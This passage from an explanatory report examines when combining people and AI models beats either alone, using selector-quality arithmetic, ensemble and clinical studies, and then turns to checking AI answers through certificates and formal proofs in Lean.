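Here γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's predictions and the truth. Suppose the truth and the model's predictions each have a variance of 1, 40 per cent of the variance in her estimates is noise, and δ is 0.5. Her expected squared error is then 0.40. Adding a suitable fixed multiple of the model's prediction is guaranteed to reduce it to 0.36 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 0.39 if their correlation is about 0.24. At a correlation of about 0.47, no multiple is guaranteed to reduce it. The test is strict because it demands a guarantee, but it is also lenient, since the rule has to beat only the scientist and not the better of the scientist and the model.

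Byun and Wilder measured error correlations in two sets of human and model forecasts. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.963, and combining the forecasts brought no improvement. This correlation should be interpreted cautiously because the shared outcome pushes it up, as it did Spiro's. The people's average squared error was also 0.514, about twice the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions, so the forecasts or their scoring may be unusual.

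The second set, predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, is more informative. The correlation was only 0.216, and the combination cut the squared error of the best adjusted human forecast by about 3 per cent. When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason as a contrarian, its squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.338 and the combination's gain grew to about 6 per cent. Such instructions are unreliable, though, since this was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task that turned a positive correlation negative.

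Amin and colleagues consider a different failing, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on facts they have already taken into account. They therefore count those facts twice. The damage depends on the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Even a weak AI helps when that share is below one half, but a weak AI does harm when it is above one half.

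Amin and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for a person whose own evidence is as informative as what everybody knew beforehand. At an overlap of 60 per cent, the AI does harm if it has less than 40 per cent as much information as the person. It helps if it has between 40 and about 120 per cent as much. Above that, the person would do better to leave the decision to the AI. Once the overlap passes 75 per cent, the pair never beats the better of the two.

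The harm is often slight. At an overlap of 60 per cent, an AI with a fifth of the person's information raises the expected squared error only from 0.500 to 0.504. The model is not based on data, and nobody has measured the overlap in a real profession. But it distinguishes having no new information from misusing it. People who discounted the shared cues correctly would gain from any AI that had new information.

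### Choosing among candidates

Averaging two answers can produce a better one than either, for instance when one estimate is too high and the other too low, but a group that chooses between them can do no better than the better of the two. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a person who only accepts or rejects an AI's answers can never beat a benchmark that takes the better answer on every item. The usual benchmark, however, is the average performance of the best member, and a group can beat that by choosing because different members may do best on different problems.

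How well the group must choose follows from three averages. M is the average quality of the candidates, O is the average quality of the best candidate on each problem, and B is the average quality of the best single solver. Selector quality, s, is how far the group gets from M to O. It is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. The average quality of the chosen answer is therefore

M + s(O − M),

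and this is higher than B only if s is greater than

s* = (B − M) / (O − M).

If the best solver averages 0.70, the team's members average 0.60, and the team's best candidate averages 0.85, then s* is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. With a selector quality of 0.8, the team would average 0.80. With a selector quality of 0.2, it would average 0.65 and would do better to use its best solver every time.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, derived this threshold for teams of language models. The algebra follows almost directly from the definitions. The main assumption is that a selector's quality stays the same when the team changes, which a strange solver may well make false. If such a solver joins the team above, raising O to 0.90 and lowering M to 0.55, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. But the group may find the newcomer's answers hard to judge. If its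 selector quality falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as a result, its average drops from 0.75 to 0.69, just below what its best member achieves alone, even though it has better candidates to choose from.

Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and two models are right on 90 and 80 per cent of questions, with unrelated errors. On 8 per cent of questions only the weaker model is right, and on 18 per cent only the stronger one is. To match the stronger model's accuracy, a person choosing between them must pick the right one in at least 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent (in the terms above, s* is 0.38). According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), the share of questions on which only the weaker model is right shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the two models' errors. At a correlation of 0.5 by its measure, the 8 per cent becomes 4 and the 18 becomes 14, so there is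 less to gain and the person must be right in 78 per cent of disagreements to match the stronger model.

### Judges, votes and blends

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested these ideas on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing poems. A diverse team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each task, as did a uniform team of three copies of Claude Opus. A panel of three other models compared each team's answers in pairs and picked the best. For the diverse team, they also tried a vote among the three contributors and a blend, in which another model combined all three answers into one. The panel then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

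The panel was judging answers it had selected, so Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the comparison with judges who had not taken part in the selection.

| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse team, panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Identical models, panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Diverse team, members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Diverse team, blended answer | 0.179 | 0.312 |

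Under independent judging, the order of the methods hardly changed, but the differences between them shrank considerably. Maryanskyy and colleagues report that win rates fell by 53 to 67 per cent, but those percentages match the fall in the gaps between the diverse team with a panel and the other three methods. That team's win rate fell by about a quarter. The independent figures come from two judges, because a third judge called 99.6 per cent of its comparisons a tie.

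The vote may have failed because each model preferred its own answer, which would produce a three-way tie and a random choice. The result for identical models is harder to trust. The independent judges declared a tie in all 756 comparisons for that team, even though some tasks were creative writing, where three runs of a model seldom give the same text. Perhaps the judges couldn't tell fairly similar answers apart.

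A bigger weakness is that Maryanskyy and colleagues compared every team with Claude Opus and not with the team's own best member, a stricter comparison they acknowledge leaving for later. If the judges preferred GPT-5.4's answers, a panel that always picked GPT-5.4 would also have had a high win rate, and diversity would have contributed nothing. In an unplanned comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku raised the original win rate to 0.929, and the independent win rate was 0.726. The researchers suggest that a weak candidate makes the best one easier to spot, but the change also removed a strong model's answers, so the cause is unclear.

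Earlier work on blending answers seems to contradict these results. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models each write an answer and another model blends them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared this method with Self-MoA, which blends several answers from the single best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the best of six models had a win rate of 53.1 per cent against reference answers by GPT-4. Blending answers from all six models gave 59.1 per cent, and blending six answers from the best model gave 65.7 per cent.

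Maryanskyy and colleagues propose that blending amounts to a selector quality of about zero, which would explain why diversity didn't help in Li and colleagues' study. But the six models' average win rate was about 37 per cent. With a selector quality of zero, the mixed blend would have scored near that figure and the uniform blend near 53 per cent, and both did far better. Blending evidently does more than choose between answers, because the merging model can take a good point from one and a correction from another, much as averaging can cancel errors. It's unclear why blending worked so well in one study and so badly in the other, as the models, tasks, judges and merging procedure all differed.

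Li and colleagues' further experiments agree better with the arithmetic of averaging. Across more than 70 mixtures on each of three tests, mixtures did better when their contributors were more accurate on average and when their answers were more varied, but accuracy mattered more on every test. On a mixed test of general knowledge, code and mathematics, where each of three models was best at one subject, the best mixture scored 60.0 per cent and six copies of the best model overall scored 59.7. Someone who knew each question's subject and used six copies of the best model for it would have scored 62.7. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and variety when they added a different model after merging 30 answers from one model on a general-knowledge test. Adding a model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points less accurate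 lowered it by more than 1.5.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A majority vote can replace checking because it needs no judge, but it can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent, and the majority on only 84.3 per cent.

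The 15 models averaged 74.6 per cent, so the selector quality needed to beat the best one is (90.5 − 74.6) / (98.4 − 74.6), or 0.67. The majority vote had a selector quality of 0.41, which is much better than picking a model at random but worse than always following Gemini. Manrique and colleagues attribute this shortfall to correlated errors, because the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

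Large differences in accuracy would have hurt the group's answer even without shared errors. If three models with unrelated errors are right 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right only 87 per cent of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strongest. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any member gives one, would have beaten the best member in every team of models it examined, but that a majority vote of three did so in only about 10 per cent of cases.

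Manrique and colleagues write that the group "knows" the answer but cannot recover it. The figure of 98.4 per cent doesn't support the first claim, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include the right one 98.7 per cent of the time. On 22 of the questions, only one to three of the 15 models were right, and some of those may have been lucky. When the candidates cover most of the options, choosing among them is no easier than answering the question. A large O is useful only if the right answer is easier to recognise than to find.

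A trained selector can make a group more accurate than its best member, even when majority voting does not. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the best of seven models answered 95.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the most popular answer was right about 89 per cent of the time. A selector trained on other groups of questions reached 96.2 per cent, and a perfect selector would have reached 99.8 per cent. On a second, harder set, the trained selector again beat the best model by about a percentage point. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also reports that trained methods can outperform every member of a group by learning from the pattern of disagreements. Such a selector needs similar questions with known answers, which are missing when a machine proposes something new.

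### Keeping the old answer

A group can keep its current answer unless it recognises a new one as better. Romaniega's example with four answers, a, b, c and d, shows how a second solver can then help. Solver 1 averages 0.75 alone because its searches from a or b get stuck at b, which is worth 1/2. Solver 2 can move from b to c, which lets those searches continue to d, which is worth 1.

Let p be the probability that the group recognises c as an improvement on b. If it does, the search ends at d, and otherwise it stays at b. Searches that start from a or b therefore end with an average value of 0.5 + 0.5p, and searches from c or d always end at 1. The overall average is

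0.75 + 0.25p.

This time, the group can gain without reaching a minimum rate of recognising the improvement. A group that recognises it only one time in five still goes from 0.75 to 0.80, because missing it leaves the group at 0.75. The effort of checking could outweigh a gain that small.

The safety depends on the group never accepting a worse answer. Suppose again that solver 2 also proposes going back from d to a, which is worth 1/4, and that the group accepts this with probability q and then stops. The average becomes 0.75 + 0.25p − 0.375q(1 + p), so solver 2 improves the average only if q is below 2p/(3 + 3p). This limit is one third, as before, if the group always recognises the good proposal. It falls as the group gets worse at recognising that proposal, to 22 per cent if the group recognises it half of the time and 11 per cent if it does so one time in five.

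## What have experiments with mixed groups of people and AI found?

People usually do better with an AI system's help than without it, but worse than the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this pattern across 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

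| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, on creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is uncertain because it rests on 34 of the 370 effects and its margin of error includes zero, although the result was significantly better than for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the inspiration for a picture or a text and let the AI fill in the routine parts.

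Whether the person or the AI was better to begin with mattered more. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the result depended on how well people chose. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People could tell real hotel reviews from fake ones 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Selector quality measures how well people choose when only one of the two answers is right, from 0 for guessing to 1 for always choosing correctly. If people and the AI made unrelated errors,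 people needed a selector quality of 0.38 to beat the AI on reviews, and they managed about 0.21. On birds they needed 0.22 to beat their own unaided score, and they managed about 0.73.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes. The losses seemed to be disappearing, but they appear again in newer experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks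 to −0.20 without eight outliers, so it is not good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

The combinations did better by this standard when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had divided the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as something to test in further experiments, because they compared many features of the studies without correcting for chance findings.

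### Advice that people ignore

Two solvers gain from each other only if they resolve their disagreements correctly often enough. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition for yes-or-no decisions and applies it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. The researchers' counts also show how often clinicians adopted the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and how often they kept their own when only they were right.

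| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final diagnosis | Adopted the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
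| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The final diagnosis beat both the clinicians and the AI in the last three studies, where the clinicians started out slightly better than the AI. In the first four, the AI was better than the clinicians, and the final diagnosis was worse than the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap, and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

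Their counts suggest a different explanation. In the four studies without a gain, clinicians lost more by ignoring the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. They kept 86 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they had not stopped correcting it. The comparison between studies is rough, because those four all used simulated AI systems and the large gain on X-rays comes from only 12 images.

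Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found much the same in ten datasets on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice 34 per cent of the time if it was right and resisted it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in most of these disagreements, so people settled only about half of them correctly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the rest. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

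Berger and colleagues used the recorded judgments to simulate a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than having people decide with the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, though it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but also in 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. On these averages, the procedure settles about 62 per cent of disagreements correctly, the same as always following the AI. It recovers the accuracy people lose by ignoring advice, but probably adds little to the AI alone.

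### A game with a visible score

The people in these studies had to decide without knowing how good either answer was. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested mixed groups on a task where everyone could immediately see how good every answer was. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, they saw a score for how close it was in meaning. A program calculated this score from how words occur together in a large body of text. The hidden word would score about 202, but players didn't know the maximum, so they had a reason to keep searching.

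Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. Each new player received the previous round's best guess and its score, and continued from there. The game therefore closely resembles Hong and Page's relay, with a value function that every player can consult without effort or error.

Li and colleagues ran 200 ten-round games in each of four main conditions. In the first, a different person played each round, and in the second, one person played every round. In the third, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In the fourth, the mixed condition, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or to Gemini, and didn't tell the people that some hints might come from an AI. They took the best score from each round and averaged these over all rounds and games. They also ran games with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, alone and mixed with Gemini.

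| Players | Average best score per round |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.1 |

Adding a second model to Gemini improved scores about a third as much as adding people did, which fits the evidence that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. All-human groups scored between the AI groups and the mixed groups.

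The difference came from how the players searched. Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify the strategy in each round. When Gemini played alone, it stayed close to the hint in 99 per cent of rounds, however poor the hint was. When the hidden word was "compass", for example, its guesses clustered around groups of words such as musical instruments. People tended to move away from low-scoring hints and stay near high-scoring ones. In an average Gemini game, only 37 per cent of the guesses were distinct words, compared with 58 per cent in a mixed game and 86 per cent when one person played alone.

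In mixed games, people scored about as well per round as they did in all-human groups, but Gemini scored much better than it did with only its own hints. The mixed groups' lead over all-human groups must therefore have come mainly from Gemini's rounds. People moved the search to a better region, and Gemini then refined what they had found. People supplied the diversity, although an alien machine is supposed to suggest what people would miss.

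Making Gemini's choices more random widened its vocabulary slightly but did not raise its score. Giving it the full history of guesses or advice from earlier players did not help either. These results fit the view that coverage matters more than randomness.

The mixed groups improved faster than the all-human groups, which had caught up by the last two rounds. The mixed groups still led overall because the measure counts all rounds equally. They also used only about half as many human guesses to reach the same result, which would matter to anyone paying for people's time.

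### Working without a score

Groups can sometimes gain without a visible score that makes good contributions easy to recognise. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and models worked separately and ranked their suggestions. A program matched different names for the same disease, gave each suggestion one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight for the source. The program used the correct answers only to set these weights, on a fifth of the cases, and the researchers tested the pooled lists on the rest.

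A physician listed the right diagnosis in about 51 per cent of cases, and the best model did so in about 66 per cent. When that model missed it, a physician listed it about 30 per cent of the time, so at least one of the two listed it in about 76 per cent of cases. Five physicians together listed it in 78 per cent. Pooling answers doesn't capture every right suggestion, but mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician made every model more accurate, as well as the combination of all five models.

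Shared wrong answers limited the accuracy of the majority vote on the Colombian law questions, which had only four options each. Zöller and colleagues used a medical terminology with more than 83,000 disorders, and when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same disorder first. When they agreed, they were probably right, so agreement could partly replace a score. Two models were more likely than a physician and a model to share a wrong diagnosis, so their agreement was weaker evidence.

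People in conversation can also use confidence as a guide. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had people and models answer medical multiple-choice questions, discuss them in writing and answer again. The table shows results for the member who was most accurate before the discussion. The leading models were Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

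| Group | Best member before discussion | Same member afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Three leading models | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Three medical students | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| A medical student and GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 82.7% |

Students who answered twice without a discussion hardly improved. Sheffer and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge-certainty diversity, which a group has if one member tends to be right where another is unsure. They asked students how confident they were, and measured a model's confidence by how often it repeated its answer. When the better member of a student–AI pair was unsure, it was right on 25 per cent of questions and its partner on 67 per cent, so it gained by deferring when unsure. In the pairs of leading models, the weaker model was no more accurate than the stronger one, however confident the stronger one was, so low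 confidence was no reason for the stronger model to defer.

This is a plausible explanation, but the four experiments used different questions and formats, and the measure explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in gains between individual groups. The students also chose which questions to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo, mostly ones they found hard, and the gain applies only to those questions, about a third of the total. On half of the questions, they saw the model's answer without discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 77 to 91 per cent, about the same as the model's 90. Confidence can also mislead, as in one conversation where a student gave up a right answer for the model's confident wrong one and became more confident.

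In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 social scientists (60 of them doctoral students) and 25 language models what makes an academic paper likely to discuss racial or gender inequality. The people and models worked alone and received no score as they worked. They predicted which features of a paper matter, such as the share of women among its authors, and which pairs of features matter in combination, then wrote theories to explain their predictions. The researchers compared the predictions with patterns from a statistical analysis of published papers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing.

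| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people pooled | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

On pairs of features for gender, neither people nor models did better than guessing. People gained more from pooling because their predictions varied 86 per cent more on average. This put people ahead on single features, even in crowds of equal size, though with the full crowds only their lead on race is statistically clear. On pairs of features for race, the average model was so much better that pooling didn't close the gap. Li and colleagues predict that combining several people with one strong model would work best, but they didn't test any mixed crowds.

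The theories themselves were harder to judge. Raters who didn't know where a theory came from preferred the models' theories, which were longer and had more causal steps. Li and colleagues found that an AI rater gave higher marks to theories with more causal paths, but having more paths was not linked to better predictions. The AI rater's marks largely agreed with those of two senior academics. A group that had to choose a theory by reading it might therefore have chosen one for being elaborate rather than accurate.

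The people and the models then saw the statistical results and could revise their theories. People made larger changes when their predictions had been further off. The models changed their texts more on average, but by about as much when they had been nearly right as when they had been badly wrong. Gemini showed a similar weakness in the word-guessing game, where it responded to bad hints much as it did to good ones. If other models share this weakness, an accurate score will help them less than it helps people, and a person who notices that the search is going badly will still be able to help.

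### Stronger models

Most of these gains involve models that are now old. Zöller and colleagues found that a physician's diagnosis helped the weakest model most and the strongest model least. Sheffer and colleagues paired students only with GPT-4 Turbo, and tested stronger models only with one another. The advantage in the word-guessing game might last longer, since GPT-5.1 did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model released five months earlier. But the prompt asked only for a one-word guess, and a newer model that plans a long search might abandon a bad hint without help. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes the understanding of such groups as still at an early stage.

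*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a position paper, argues that people should move towards specifying tasks and verifying results as models overtake experts. Participants in these experiments could all attempt the task themselves, so they could compare the AI's answer with their own. The experiments therefore don't test how well people can specify and verify work on problems beyond their reach, where someone checking a proof or a design would have no answer of their own to compare it with.

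Even when people have their own answers, a stronger model makes it harder for them to help. If a person is right 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the person must choose the right answer in 69 per cent of disagreements for the pair to match the model alone. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 83 per cent. People in Berger and colleagues' datasets chose correctly in about half of disagreements. With a reliable score showing which answer was right, the person and the 95 per cent model could together reach 99 per cent accuracy.

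## How can people check an answer without following how it was found?

People who have no answer of their own to compare with an AI system's answer need other evidence that it is correct. On some problems, a machine can supply a certificate, an object delivered with the answer that lets others confirm it with far less work than finding it would have taken. People checking a certificate don't need to know how the machine searched or believe what it reports about the search. Depending on the check, they may have to trust only their own arithmetic, or they may have to trust a program and the wording of a theorem, or a laboratory's instruments.

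### Finding factors and multiplying them

Suppose someone wants to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. The obvious method is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, which is 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking this answer takes one multiplication:

83 × 97 = (83 × 100) − (83 × 3) = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

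The pair 83 and 97 is the certificate. A cleverer solver might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and reach the same pair without dividing. A third might find it by a process nobody can describe. However the pair was found, the same multiplication checks it. The gap in effort between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can occupy a large cluster of computers for weeks, while the multiplication takes one computer a fraction of a second.

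With a check like this, a group's selector quality is close to 1 however strange the solver is, and a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. But the check tests only the proposed answer. If a machine proposed 81 × 99, which is 8,019, a person could reject the pair without learning whether 8,051 has factors.

Some claims have no pair of factors that a person can multiply to check them. If the machine reports that 8,053 is prime, the obvious check is to repeat the search by dividing 8,053 by all 24 primes up to 89 and confirming that each division leaves a remainder. Mathematicians have shorter proofs for large primes, called certificates, but a person can rely on them only with a theorem that explains why they work.

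### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a certificate that people can check directly, just as they can check a pair of factors. A polynomial map takes the coordinates of a point and calculates new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant is calculated from how fast each new coordinate changes as each old one changes. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone in a small region around that point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) record in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on 20 July and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it.

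Terence Tao writes the map out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. It turns a point (x, y, z) into (u, v, w), where

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

To refute the conjecture, a person has to confirm two things. One is that the map sends different points to the same place, which takes only arithmetic with fractions. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first part of u is then −1/8 × 13/2 = −13/16, and the second is 9/4 × 1/4 = 9/16.

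| Point (x, y, z) | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The map sends all three points to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one point back to all three, which no map can do.

A person also has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see where x and y are both 0, because the rates of change there are 0, 0, 1 for u; 3z, 1, 0 for v; and 2, 0, 0 for w, and their determinant is −2 whatever z is. But the conjecture concerns every point, so a person has to expand the whole expression and check that everything except −2 cancels. Algebra software does this at once, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short program for it.

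Someone could also test the determinant at random points. Tao notes that it could in principle contain terms of degree up to 18. If it were anything other than the constant −2, a standard result about polynomials implies that it would still equal −2 at a point with coordinates chosen randomly from a million whole numbers at most 18 times in a million. Testing two such points would make a mistake extremely unlikely.

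Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" and thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would have found the map by brute force. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, but a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos and colleagues repeated the check in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

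### Certificates of error

A counterexample shows that a general claim is wrong, and a mistake in a long argument can often be shown just as briefly. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a person who could never confirm a 50-page proof may still be able to judge whether a disputed step follows from the one before. They propose testing AI systems this way, with models looking for errors in one another's answers and people ruling on the disputed points. An error confirmed by a person shows that the answer is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the answer is right.

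On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems within hours. Another mathematician could look into one of those problems without reading all 940 pages. But if the readers had found nothing, nobody would have known whether the draft was correct or its mistakes were well hidden. A formal proof removes this uncertainty because a computer checks every step.

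### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In a proof assistant such as Lean, somebody writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. Every proof must then pass through a small trusted component called the kernel, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*.

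The kernel performs a great many extremely simple checks. Suppose a library contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even and another that 12 is a multiple of 4, and a new proof combines them to conclude that 12 is even. The kernel checks that the first statement applies to any whole number, that 12 is a whole number, and that the second proof establishes exactly the condition the first requires. If the second proof were about 16, the kernel would reject the combination, even though 12 is even.

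The kernel can check a proof without information about why anyone chose a step or whether it was sensible to try. It can therefore check steps proposed by any program, however strange the program's methods are. If the program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof instead of accepting the result as a theorem.

People have long been able to check proofs this way, but they seldom did because formal proofs took so much work to write. Machines can now write them for their own answers. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

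### Seventeen million lines

On the day Vakil posted the human draft, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had helped find. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

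The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. They first worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The answers below come from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

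| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
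| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

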